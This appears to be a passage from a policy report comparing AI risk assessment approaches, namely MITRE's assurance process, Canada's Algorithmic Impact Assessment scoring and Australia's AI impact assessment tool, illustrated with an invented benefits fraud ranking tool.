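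This would make the reasons for a rating easier to check, but Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that the method has not had a real trial. Their formula also multiplies ratings from 1 to 5, so Krisper's objection applies to it. If the organisation gave its own controls the top score of 5, the formula would put the remaining risk at zero.

The evidence on whether assessors agree is mixed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to questions about mental health. Only about 16% of the variation in their likelihood ratings, and 19% in their severity ratings, reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. Much of the disagreement was systematic and came from the experts' different clinical approaches, so asking them to take more care would probably not have removed it.

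Agreement was much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents. Eight participants used a detailed rubric to make 21 narrow judgements about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity band from those judgements. The band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. This does not establish that the original rater was right, and security threats may be easier to rate than conversations about mental health. Still, it suggests that detailed questions can make ratings more repeatable, whereas MITRE's scales have only a short phrase for each level.

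Expertise alone does not remove the difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. Their typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. A method based on the worst credible impact focuses attention on these outcomes.

Numerical estimates are the main alternative. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure and applies it to cyber attacks that use AI. Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree and to discover that a forecast was wrong. If the department estimates 40 severe cases and finds 90, it learns that its estimate was too low, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm could be consistent with either number. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which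 also argues for numbers, does not claim that they are more accurate, and accepts that they are only as good as their assumptions.

### Is a rough ranking good enough for a first step?

MITRE can reasonably reply to these criticisms that the protocol is for discovery. Ward and colleagues present it as a way to find and order concerns before anyone measures or reduces the risks. The client has to give a reason for each rating, and the final order comes from a discussion that uses the matrix only as a guide. If a rough rating leads testers to the right problem, a more precise one might not be worth the effort.

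The reply works better for ratings that are too high than for those that are too low. A department that overrates explainability wastes some time on tests but discovers the mistake, whereas if it underrates explainability or drops it from the top six, nobody may ever measure it.

Correcting a bad ranking through measurement may also be expensive. If the true rate of severe harm is 1 in 500, a random sample of 500 claims has about a 37% chance of containing no cases. The department would need several thousand claims to be reasonably sure of seeing the problem, and would have to follow claimants long enough to learn what happened to them. It is unlikely to fund this work if the risk was rated low in the first interview.

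### From the interview to the assurance process

In MITRE's *A Repeatable Process for Assuring AI-enabled Systems* (2024), Robbins, Eris and colleagues define AI assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life, so that the system works effectively and benefits its stakeholders. They drew on risk management standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO 14971 but put more emphasis on whether a system does its job. Under their definition, a tool for detecting benefits fraud would have an assurance problem if it found no extra fraud, even if it harmed nobody.

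The process has four steps, which an organisation should complete before deployment and repeat until it reaches the level of assurance it wants:

1. Discover assurance needs. The assessor studies the system's purpose, its surroundings, how people might misuse it, and problems with similar systems.

2. Characterise and prioritise risks. The assessor makes rough estimates of severity, likelihood and tolerance from expert opinion, published sources and early tests.

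3. Evaluate risks. Testers examine the algorithm alone, as part of the larger system, with users, and in real operating conditions. A project at an early stage can use something much lighter, such as asking caseworkers to try a paper version of the ranking screen.

4. Manage risks. The organisation avoids, reduces, shares or transfers each risk, records whatever residual risk remains, and evaluates the system again.

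The Risk Discovery Protocol covers the first step and much of the second. The assessor records the results of all four steps in an assurance plan, which stays with the system for the rest of the system's life. The plan has 13 components in three groups.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | A possible entry for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the assurance work | The activities, their resources and deadlines, who carries them out and approves the results, and how the organisation's AI policies apply | The official who can refuse to approve the launch |
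| Describing the system | The problem, the intended use and its effects; requirements, with reasons; and a risk assessment | Caseworkers must correctly identify the main reason for a flag in at least 95 of 100 sample claims |
| Maintaining assurance | Protocols for documents, system versions, changes, reported problems, monitoring and testing | A new data source means repeating the explanation tests |

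The requirements and the estimates of harm and likelihood must all be testable. This improves on the risk card, because a tester cannot confirm or refute a rating of "high" until someone attaches a number to it.

Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that some stakeholders may want more assurance than the process has achieved and consider the residual risk too high. There is also no standard for deciding how much assurance a system needs, given how serious its consequences could be. Robbins and colleagues compare the field to cyber security two decades earlier.

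Government users had similar concerns. At a MITRE summit in June 2024, attended by more than 150 people from over 20 US agencies, speakers agreed that assessors should examine a particular use of AI and not just the model. MITRE's account of the event, *AI Assurance – Challenges, Maturity, and Paths Forward* (2024), also records a worry about cost. The effort has to be in proportion to the risk, and that again depends on getting the first estimate roughly right.

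### The hospital robot

MITRE tried the process on five systems: a search tool for policies, a tool that recommends courses of action, an augmented reality microscope, a biometric system and a hospital robot. It has published the most detail about the robot, a prototype that finds a patient, measures their vital signs with a camera and enters the results in their medical record.

Robbins and colleagues started the assurance plan while the robot was still under development. Some of the needs they found went beyond ordinary safety. For example, patients and clinicians had to be willing to accept the robot, so it should not waste their time.

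The first risk assessment listed two main hazards. The robot might misidentify a patient, which would put the vital signs in someone else's record and could lead to the wrong treatment. It might also get lost, which would usually do less harm, mostly by delaying care, but was likely to happen often.

The team redesigned the robot to deal with both. It changed the software so that a patient mix-up would require several unlikely, independent failures. The team also added a separate positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS, to check the robot's location and limit the harm if the robot got lost.

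New parts can fail in new ways, so the team repeated the process and identified 58 risks in the completed system. It tested the robot offline, in simulation, in physical trials and with human participants. Robbins and colleagues concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, although they found that several components could still be improved.

The team did not carry out the long-term part of the plan. It worked out how to review and test future changes, for instance, but only as a concept. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether assurance would last through software updates, staff turnover and months of use in a busy hospital.

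The pilot also does not provide strong evidence that the risks were under control. Robbins and colleagues do not give failure rates, the number of participants or the threshold for "adequate". MITRE also built the robot, assessed it and reported the results. The pilot most strongly supports repeating the assessment after a redesign, because a team that stopped after fixing the two main hazards would not have examined the risks its fixes introduced.

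### What the five pilots taught MITRE

The most important lesson was that an unmet need can lead to several impacts, and several unmet needs can lead to the same impact. Severity and likelihood can differ for each path from need to impact.

This is awkward for a card that links one need to one impact. A benefit claimant might lose their home because the data were wrong, the caseworker could not understand the flag and there was no quick appeal. The same eviction could appear on three cards, for "accurate", "explainable" and "support feedback and redress", and anyone who added up the cards would count it three times. If the department dealt only with the highest-ranked card, say by improving the explanations, the claimant might understand the mistake but still be unable to correct it in time.

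The robot team avoided this trap by starting from the hazard. They asked what would have to go wrong for the robot to record data for the wrong patient, then arranged the system so that it would take several failures together. The benefits department could do the same with evictions. If a wrong flag, a careless review and a failed appeal each had a 1 in 10 chance and were independent, all three would coincide in 1 claim in 1,000, or 20 a year. But if caseworkers accepted whatever the tool flagged, the review would catch no errors, and the figure would be 200 a year.

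A more practical lesson is that assessors need to agree the scope at the start, because some problems, such as compliance with federal accessibility rules, need different tools. They also have to spend a lot of time talking to developers and users, who have different priorities and often use different words for the same thing. Clients can stop after any step and still have something useful, and Robbins and colleagues found the first report on a system and its needs valuable by itself.

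Some concerns have no ready-made measurement. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough specialist knowledge about the task, which limited the validity of the system's outputs. A tester using standard metrics could have missed this problem, but asking experienced staff how they did the job might have revealed it quickly.

Ariel Kapusta, who worked on MITRE's process, later helped develop an assurance framework for the US Department of Defense that starts from claims about a system (Jin and Kapusta, 2025). Starting from claims seems better suited to harms with several causes. The benefits department could begin with the claim that nobody will lose their home because of an uncorrected flag, then support it with evidence about the data, the explanations and the appeals procedure.

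## Canada's scored impact questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must answer 106 questions about an automated system before they use it to make decisions about people. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the department must then meet the safeguards listed for that level. MITRE's protocol works in the opposite order, because the assessor starts with a list of needs and then uses impacts to rank them.

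The questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and was last amended in June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that sets management rules for departments, maintains both.

### Which systems need an assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five conditions, and a system needs an assessment if it meets all of them:

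- One of about 97 federal departments and agencies uses it.

- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.

- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

- It replaces or assists human judgement.

- It is in production. A pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about real people.

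The technology a system uses does not affect whether it needs an assessment. Even a simple set of rules needs one if it stands in for an official's judgement. An advanced AI model that only filters spam does not, nor does a program that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

The directive would cover the benefits ranking tool even though a caseworker makes the final decision. The Secretariat's examples of covered uses include estimating the probability of fraud and generating a score about a client. This scope is broader than many people would expect from the phrase "automated decision-making".

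Some institutions are outside the directive because of the laws that created them. The most important is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays the Canada Child Benefit. The directive would not apply to the ranking tool if it belonged to that agency. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

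When the government amended the directive, it gave departments a year to bring their existing systems into line with the new version. The deadline was 24 June 2026, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, which comes from a digital services company.

### Who answers the questions, and when

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the head of the department, responsible for the assessment. In practice a project team fills in the questionnaire. The Secretariat's official guide to it, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, recommends a team with expertise in the service, its clients, the data and the system's design. The team must also consult the department's lawyers, and the guide directs it to privacy officials and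 diversity specialists.

The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, so that the result can shape the project, and again shortly before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system the department built. The department then publishes the final results in English and French on the Open Government Portal. After that, it must review the assessment on a regular schedule and update it whenever the system's functions or scope change.

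The questions fall into eight areas. The last column of the table shows an invented set of scores for the benefits tool.

| Area | What the team describes | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | What it does, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns during use, how it uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | 9 |
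| Decision | The decision that the system makes or supports | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | Sources, personal information, security, accuracy and bias | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Total risk** | | **65** | **169** | **98** |
| Consultations | Whom the team consulted, when, and what it did about their concerns | 4 | 10 | 6 |
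| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, reasons for decisions, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **Total mitigation** | | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The questionnaire had 85 questions in late 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed additions, some of which would suit a fraud tool well. One was whether any variable could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Another was how serious it would be for someone if the system wrongly included or overlooked them.

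### The scoring rule

The points from the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score, and those from the other two areas add up to the mitigation score. The current score, which determines the level, then depends on a single threshold:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum attainable, the current score equals the raw impact score.

- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

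A department needs at least 62 of the 77 points to reach the 80% required for the deduction. The current score, as a percentage of the 169 risk points, falls into one of four ranges. The descriptions of how long impacts last come from the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Impact | How long impacts often last |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little or none | Brief and reversible |
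| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible |
| III | 51% to 75% | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high | Permanent and irreversible |

The benefits tool has 98 of 169 risk points, or 58%, which would put it at level III. Its 62 mitigation points are just enough for the 15% deduction. This lowers the risk score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which puts the tool at level II.

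With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at level III. The deduction is all or nothing, so a single mitigation point could decide the level. For most systems, the deduction doesn't change the level, because it does so only when the raw score is slightly above a cut-off, at roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 58% or 76% to 88%. A system with a raw score of 70% would fall to 59.5% and stay at level III however well the department managed its risks.

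Data is worth 55 points and impact 52, so a system's effects on people account for less than a third of the maximum raw score. A system with all 52 impact points and none in any other area would score 31%, which is level II. No real system would score this way, but the example shows that severe harm to people cannot by itself produce a high rating. MITRE's matrix has the opposite problem, because the single worst credible impact determines the whole severity rating.

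Mitigation points are also interchangeable. A department with full marks for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy would have 67 of the 77 points, or 87%, so it could earn the deduction without consulting anyone.

### What changes between level III and level II

The table shows what the drop would mean for the benefits tool under the 2023 version of the directive's requirements.

| Requirement | Level III | Level II |
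|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Apparently the same as at level II | At least one qualified expert reviews the system, and the department publishes the review or a summary |
| Notice | A plain-language notice wherever people use the service, plus published details of how the system works, its training data and the results of any audits | The plain-language notice only |
| Explanation | Anyone refused a benefit receives an explanation of that decision | The department publishes a general explanation of common decisions |
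| Human involvement | People must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision | The system may make decisions without direct human involvement |
| Training | Documentation and compulsory courses | Documentation |
| Approval to operate | The head of the department | None |

The change to explanations would probably matter most to claimants. If a woman's payments stopped after the tool flagged her claim, she would be entitled at level III to an explanation of her own case. At level II, she might find only a web page describing how the tool usually works, which would not help her discover that her employer's payroll record was wrong.

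The change to human involvement would have no immediate effect, because caseworkers already make the final decision. Level II would allow the department to remove them from that role later. But that would be a major change of function, so the department would have to update the assessment first, and the new answers might well push the score back up.

If the government kept to its 2024 proposals, the June 2025 amendments narrowed some of these differences. The Secretariat wanted to require notice at every level and to replace the extra documentation at levels III and IV with a link to the published explanation. It also wanted the assistant deputy minister to approve systems at levels I and II, which had needed no formal approval. For systems that can decide alone, it proposed that staff at least check quality, receive alerts about undesirable outputs and be able to override decisions.

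The deduction gives departments a reason to invest in mitigation early, and a well-managed system is arguably less dangerous and needs fewer compulsory safeguards. But the safeguards a department already has may have little to do with the ones the deduction lets it skip. Encrypting claimants' records and testing the data for errors are both worthwhile, but neither gives a claimant the reasons for a decision.

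The final level can also conflict with the directive's descriptions. The benefits tool's score of 49.3% places it in a level whose effects are described as short-term and probably reversible, but a claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped could lose her home, which is hard to reverse.

### Fixed requirements instead of chosen priorities

The directive covers many of the same needs as MITRE's list. Its rules on explanation correspond to "explainable", those on appeals to "feedback and redress", and those on documentation to "traceable". The main difference is that MITRE's client decides which needs count and can drop an expensive one, whereas the directive sets requirements that Canadian departments must meet. A department cannot drop explanations at level III to spend the money on accuracy instead. Some requirements apply at every level, including legal advice, testing and monitoring, and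 telling people how they can challenge a decision.

This gives claimants a more dependable minimum, but it doesn't account for the reasons behind a score. Suppose two systems both score 55%, one mainly because it handles sensitive data and the other because its mistakes could leave people without an income. Both must meet the same requirements, although the first may need better security and the second a faster appeals process. MITRE's interview is better at finding such differences. The Canadian level could set the minimum requirements, and a discussion of each system's specific needs could add to them.

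### How well do departments comply?

There is no reliable compliance rate. Departments publish assessments one at a time, and the Secretariat's main guidance gives neither a total nor the number of systems that should have an assessment. Without the number of systems, even an exact count of published assessments would be little help in working out how many are missing.

Some departments do keep their assessments up to date. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes the immigration department's assessment of a tool for study permit extensions, which the department released in November 2025 and modified the following March. The department also modified its November 2023 assessment of a work permit tool a year later.

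The government had also released an early version of an AI register by late November 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from published assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The published assessments clearly do not cover all the government's AI systems, but this is weak evidence of non-compliance, because many systems in the register may play no part in administrative decisions and so need no assessment.

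The stronger evidence comes from the government's own reviews. During the third review, in 2022, outside experts and officials asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for a public register, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find. A second round of consultation produced 17 written submissions, and people again asked for more openness, this time through open data on compliance. The Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* left two of the harder questions for later: how the scoring works, and whether the safeguards for low-impact projects are adequate.

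By late 2024, the Secretariat's stated goals included to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that compliance was incomplete and that nobody was checking it systematically. The Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview.

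At least part of this seems to have survived. The current guide tells departments to "review, approve and update" their assessments, and it refers to two reporting requirements, up from one in the 2023 directive. The government's summary of the 2025 amendments mentions stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more detailed questions about systems and their impacts. An annual overview would be the best evidence yet on missing and late assessments. None appeared in the government's list of progress up to November 2025, but the amendments were only five months old then.

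Scores will still be difficult to compare over time. The research group World Privacy Forum (2024) noted that the criteria and the scoring algorithm had changed since the tool began, and that the officials in charge called the tool a work in progress. The same score may therefore mean something different today than it did in 2022.

### A real benefits tool at level I

One published assessment covers a machine-learning tool that helps to prioritise work on Employment Insurance claims, a task fairly similar to that of the invented benefits tool. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation, with no deduction. This put the tool at level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review, notify claimants or analyse how the tool might affect different groups.

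The low rating may be correct. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, and a separate branch reviews issues that clients have not declared. But a client who receives no notice of the tool has less reason to ask. If the government adopted its proposal for notice at every level, it has fixed this problem.

The invented tool scored more than three times as many points, partly because it looks for fraud and can lead to a loss of income. Some of the gap could also come from how each team interpreted the questions. The Secretariat could measure this by asking two teams to score the same system separately. It does not appear to have published such a test, so there is little direct evidence on how leniently departments score their own systems.

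### Departments mark their own work

The most serious criticism of the questionnaire is that the people who want to launch a system also score it, so they have reason to keep the rating low. The rules are public and the online tool explains each result, which is good for transparency but also lets a team see which answers would bring a score of 52% down to 50%. A team could lower its score without being dishonest by settling every doubtful question in its own favour.

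The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate risk when applied to risk questions. A team that has never investigated whether its tool harms disabled claimants can receive a lower score than one that has investigated and found a problem. The effect is probably largest at the design stage, when teams know least. The second assessment should correct some of it if teams have found the answers by then.

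Publication is the safeguard that applies to every system. Journalists, researchers and claimants' organisations can read a department's answers and object to implausible ones. But they don't see the evidence behind the answers, which departments have to provide only on request, and they can't object to an assessment that a department never published.

Peer review is more thorough because an expert can examine the system itself. The department has to publish the findings before launch, and under the 2023 directive reviewers can come from universities, research organisations, other parts of government and commercial firms. The 2024 proposals would have required reviewers to examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. They would also have stopped departments from publishing a technical description in a peer-reviewed journal in place of a review, since a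 journal's referees are unlikely to consider all the ethical questions.

Reviewers are also more likely than most British assessors to get access to the software they review. When a department buys proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it. The UK's recruitment guidance gives buyers no such right.

Independence is weaker because departments select their own reviewers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and may pay those from commercial firms. Approval by an assistant deputy minister brings in a senior official, but that official runs the programme and may want the system in use.

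The bigger gap is at level I, which requires no peer review. If a department underrates a system badly enough to place it at level I, it avoids the check that might have revealed the mistake. The Secretariat could reduce this risk cheaply by sending a random sample of level I assessments to independent reviewers each year. It could also reverse the instruction on unknown answers and require teams to assume the worst about a risk until they have investigated it.

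Enforcement depends on the government policing itself. The 2023 directive allows the Treasury Board to impose any consequence available under the Financial Administration Act, but the legal writer Mabkhout, citing this directive as an example, argues that such instruments lack truly binding legal status. A claimant might struggle to win a case on the sole ground that a department had skipped its assessment. She would probably have to rely on officials' general duty to treat people fairly, and would first have to find out that the department had used the tool.

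## Australia's assurance framework and impact assessment tool

Australian federal officials who want to use AI fill in a single form that covers both impacts and assurance needs. They first rate eight kinds of risk. If every rating is low, they can stop, but if any is medium or high, they must answer a longer series of questions about fairness, explainability, accountability and other needs. Australian officials have to explain in their own words how they will meet each need, whereas in Canada a score determines a fixed set of safeguards.

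Several Australian documents have similar names. The national framework is a set of principles and practices that the federal, state and territory governments agreed on in June 2024. The federal assessment form comes from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets AI policy for federal agencies. The DTA also called its 2024 trial version an "assurance framework", but renamed it the AI impact assessment tool after agencies found the titles confusing. New South Wales, the most populous state, has had its own compulsory assessment since 2022.

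### The national framework

Under the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), each government writes its own policies to suit its laws. The framework contains no form, score or pass mark. iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework* reports that none of the governments has to copy the compulsory assessments in New South Wales.

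The framework has five "cornerstones", which are meant to help governments apply ethical principles:

- Governance: policy or business teams should lead AI projects, with support from technologists, and senior officials should know which uses they answer for.

- Data governance: agencies should keep their data accurate, reliable and representative.

- A risk-based approach: agencies should judge each use separately and look at the risks again when a project moves from one phase to the next.

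- Standards: agencies should follow relevant ones, such as ISO/IEC 42001, where practical.

- Procurement: contracts should make clear who is accountable, give the agency access to information and require proof of performance tests.

The governments also list practices under each of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which the national science agency (CSIRO) and the federal industry department published in 2019.

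| Principle | Examples of the practices |
|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Record the purpose of the project, consider alternatives without AI, and consult the people it may affect |
| Human-centred values | Comply with human rights law and involve people with different experiences |
| Fairness | Decide what fairness means for this use and comply with anti-discrimination law |
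| Privacy protection and security | Use personal information only where this is necessary and proportionate |
| Reliability and safety | Run a small pilot, test and monitor the system, and be ready to switch it off |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people about the use of AI, keep a register of uses, and explain outcomes simply |
| Contestability | Tell people how to object, and have a human review their case promptly |
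| Accountability | Name the people responsible, train staff, and guard against overreliance on AI |

Most of this is as general as the UK's five principles, but the advice on systems that are hard to explain is more specific. An agency that goes ahead with one should record its reasons, supervise the system more closely, and still be able to explain any administrative decision the system influences. The benefits department could therefore use an opaque model to rank claims, but would have to be able to tell a claimant why her payments had stopped.

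### From the threshold to the full assessment

The federal form turns these principles into questions about a particular project. In the 2024 pilot version, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *2. Purpose and expected benefits* reproduces, an official described the project and then carried out a threshold assessment, a short first assessment to decide whether the project needed a full one. It consisted of nine questions about risk. For each risk, the official chose a consequence and a likelihood and read the rating off a matrix:

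| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Only 6 of the 25 combinations produce a low rating, and a major or severe consequence never does, however unlikely it is. The matrix is therefore more cautious than MITRE's, in which even a catastrophe counts as a low risk if it is rare enough. One medium rating required a full assessment unless the agency abandoned the project or changed its scope, function or risk controls until every rating was low. Good ratings elsewhere could not offset a medium one, although they can in Canada's total score.

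The full assessment had a section for each remaining principle and a final review. Officials answered most questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and an explanation. For the benefits tool, they would have had to deal with the following:

- Fairness: what a fair outcome is and how to measure it. The department might have to choose between treating similar claims alike and flagging disabled and non-disabled claimants at similar rates, because a tool cannot always do both.

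- Reliability and safety: whether the data and any purchased model suit the task, what tests and pilots have found, and how staff will monitor the tool and switch it off. A separate question covers data about Indigenous people, which a national benefits system would almost certainly hold.

- Privacy protection and security: whether the tool needs all the personal information it uses, whether anyone has assessed the effect on privacy, and whether the system has security approval.

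- Transparency and explainability: whom the department has consulted, what it will publish, what records it will keep, and how it will explain the tool's results.

- Contestability: whether claimants will learn that AI materially influenced a decision about them, and whether they can challenge it in time.

- Accountability: who is responsible for what, and how the department trains the people who use the tool.

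- Human-centred values: whether people with suitably diverse backgrounds took part in the project, and whether the tool is consistent with human rights law. The DTA recommends leaving the human rights question until after the other sections, when the official knows more about the project.

- Internal review: a lawyer states whether the use is legal, and a governance body inside the agency decides whether to accept the risks, ask for changes or recommend stopping.

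### What officials write about accountability and explainability

The accountability section of the pilot form was mainly a list of names. The DTA wanted one person to be responsible for how staff used the AI's results, one for monitoring its performance and one for its data. It advised against giving all three jobs to the same person.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) revised the form in 2025 and moved these roles to the opening section. Under accountability, officials now explain how the human decision-maker stays in charge, according to the DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). The table gives invented entries for the benefits tool.

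| Subject | A possible entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible people | The head of claims review answers for decisions made with the ranking. The performance manager checks error rates every month and can switch the tool off. The chief data officer answers for the claims and payroll records. |
| Control over decisions | Caseworkers can disregard the ranking. They must record their own reasons before they stop a payment, and a team leader must agree. |
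| Explanation of results | Yes. For every claim, the tool stores the three details that raised its rank the most, together with the data and model version it used. |

On explainability, the guidance advises officials to check whether the agency can access the inputs, the logic behind a particular result, the features that contributed to it and an automatic log of events. It describes a good explanation as one that focuses on the factors that mattered most, suits the audience, and shows why the system produced one result and not another. For example, a claimant would know which record to dispute if the department told her, "Your claim ranked highly because your employer reported $400 a week more than you did. If the figures had matched, we would not have selected it."

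The names are easy to check, but the "yes" on explanations is much harder to verify. An official could answer "yes" because the software displays three reasons, without testing whether they are the real reasons or whether caseworkers understand them. The guidance suggests "acceptance criteria", measurable conditions that show when a potential harm is under control. The department could adopt one for explanations, but agencies are only asked to consider them.

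The pilot form combined needs and impacts in a risk summary table. The Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Internal review and next steps* explains that officials had to list every medium or high risk from the threshold assessment and every "no" from the later sections. If the benefits tool's rankings could not be explained, the governance body would see that gap beside the risk of harm to claimants. The connection was fairly loose, because officials did not have to rate the risk that remained after a "no".

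The 2025 version is looser still. Under its guidance, officials should list the medium and high threshold risks, what they have done about each one, and the residual risk. The guidance no longer mentions the "no" answers. Poor explainability is not one of the threshold risks, so it might reach the summary only if an official connected it with one that is, such as harm to individuals.

### What the pilot found

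Twenty-one federal agencies volunteered for the pilot, which ran from September to November 2024, and assessed 43 uses of AI. Of these, 22 were low-risk and stopped at the threshold assessment, 14 continued beyond it, and the agencies did not specify the type of assessment for the other 7. Only two uses had a high risk rating.

None of the 14 longer assessments was finished during the pilot, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. None got through legal review, and only a few reached a governance body. The pilot therefore provides reasonable evidence about the threshold questions but very little about the part of the form that covers assurance needs in detail.

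In nearly 90% of the 23 survey responses, participants said they completed the assessment document within five working days, and about half of the assessments involved no more than four people. But 13 of the responses covered only the threshold assessment, and almost half gave no duration for the whole process. One assessment took more than 20 working days and involved more than 20 officials, including privacy, legal, fraud and cyber security staff. Assessing the benefits tool would probably be closer to that case than to the typical one.

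About two-thirds of the responses indicated that the form had revealed risks the agency's existing processes would have missed. For usefulness, 57% rated it four out of five and no one rated it five. Around 40% reported that the assessment had led to changes in the project, which is probably better evidence of its value than the ratings.

Users had the most trouble with the threshold ratings. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses mentioned the risk assessment as particularly challenging. Officials had to rate each risk after allowing for any safeguards, including planned ones, so they had to judge both the risk and how well the safeguards were likely to work. Participants observed that assessors "don't know what they don't know", and less experienced officials tended to underrate risks or miss them altogether.

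This is a serious problem for a threshold assessment, because an official who overlooks a risk never reaches the questions that might have revealed it. The DTA suspected that this had happened in the pilot and that some uses rated low-risk should have gone on to the longer assessment.

Legal review was the other main obstacle. Agency lawyers wanted to know exactly what they were approving. They usually needed at least several weeks, and some agencies would have had to pay for outside advice.

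### What changed in the 2025 tool

The DTA published the new tool in December 2025. The most useful change is that officials now rate inherent risk, which is the risk with only the agency's existing, standard controls in place. The benefits department could no longer get a low rating by promising a new appeals team. To avoid a full assessment, it would have to change what its AI system did, perhaps by using the system only to check that claim forms were complete.

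When officials are unsure of a rating or disagree about it, they must choose the higher one. This is safer than Canada's rule on unknown answers, though it doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of.

The DTA considered a checklist of features that would automatically raise a risk rating above low. The guidance has no such checklist, so ratings still depend heavily on what the assessor knows. It lists areas that need particular care, including health, recruitment and the profiling of individuals, but does not treat uses in these areas as automatically high-risk.

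The tool no longer requires a lawyer's signature. Officials now identify the laws that apply and record whether they have sought legal advice. They summarise only the subject of the advice, because the agency could later have to disclose any content they include. Nobody completed the signature step in the pilot, but without it no one has to state that the use is legal. The guidance still calls for legal advice before an agency automates a decision under an Act of Parliament. Such automation generally requires express authority in legislation. The tool also no longer has a separate step for external review of high residual risks.

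### The policy now in force

Agencies used the pilot form voluntarily, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) makes assessments compulsory for most federal departments and agencies. The current version took effect on 15 December 2025. Agencies must start assessing new uses by 15 December 2026 and deal with existing uses by 30 April 2027.

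The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* lists the tests for whether a use needs an assessment. It needs one if any of these applies:

- The AI's use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm.

- It will materially influence administrative decisions.

- The public may interact with it, or feel a significant effect from it, without human review.

- It uses personal, sensitive or security-classified information.

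- The DTA has directed agencies to treat it as an elevated risk.

The benefits tool would meet at least three of these tests. Early experiments are exempt if they harm nobody, create no privacy or security risk and do not commit the agency to going ahead. The policy covers only AI, so a benefits tool that followed fixed rules might fall outside it, whereas the Canadian directive applies regardless of the technology. After the pilot, the DTA proposed clearer advice on how to distinguish AI from older rules-based software.

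An agency must start its assessment at the design stage and finish it before the system goes live. It can use the DTA's form, or its own process if that process includes everything in the form and rates risks at least as high. If the system's scope, use or operation changes materially, officials must recheck the assessment.

Each assessment has an assessing officer, who completes the form and recommends what to do, and an approving officer, who must agree with the risk ratings and the recommendation. The agency must also appoint an accountable owner for the use, who may be one of these two officers. If the inherent risk is high, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *AI use case impact assessment* requires that a board or senior executive oversee the use, that the agency report it to the DTA once it has decided to deploy it, and that someone review it at least every 12 months. If the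 risk is medium, the agency only has to consider whether to involve a board or senior executive.

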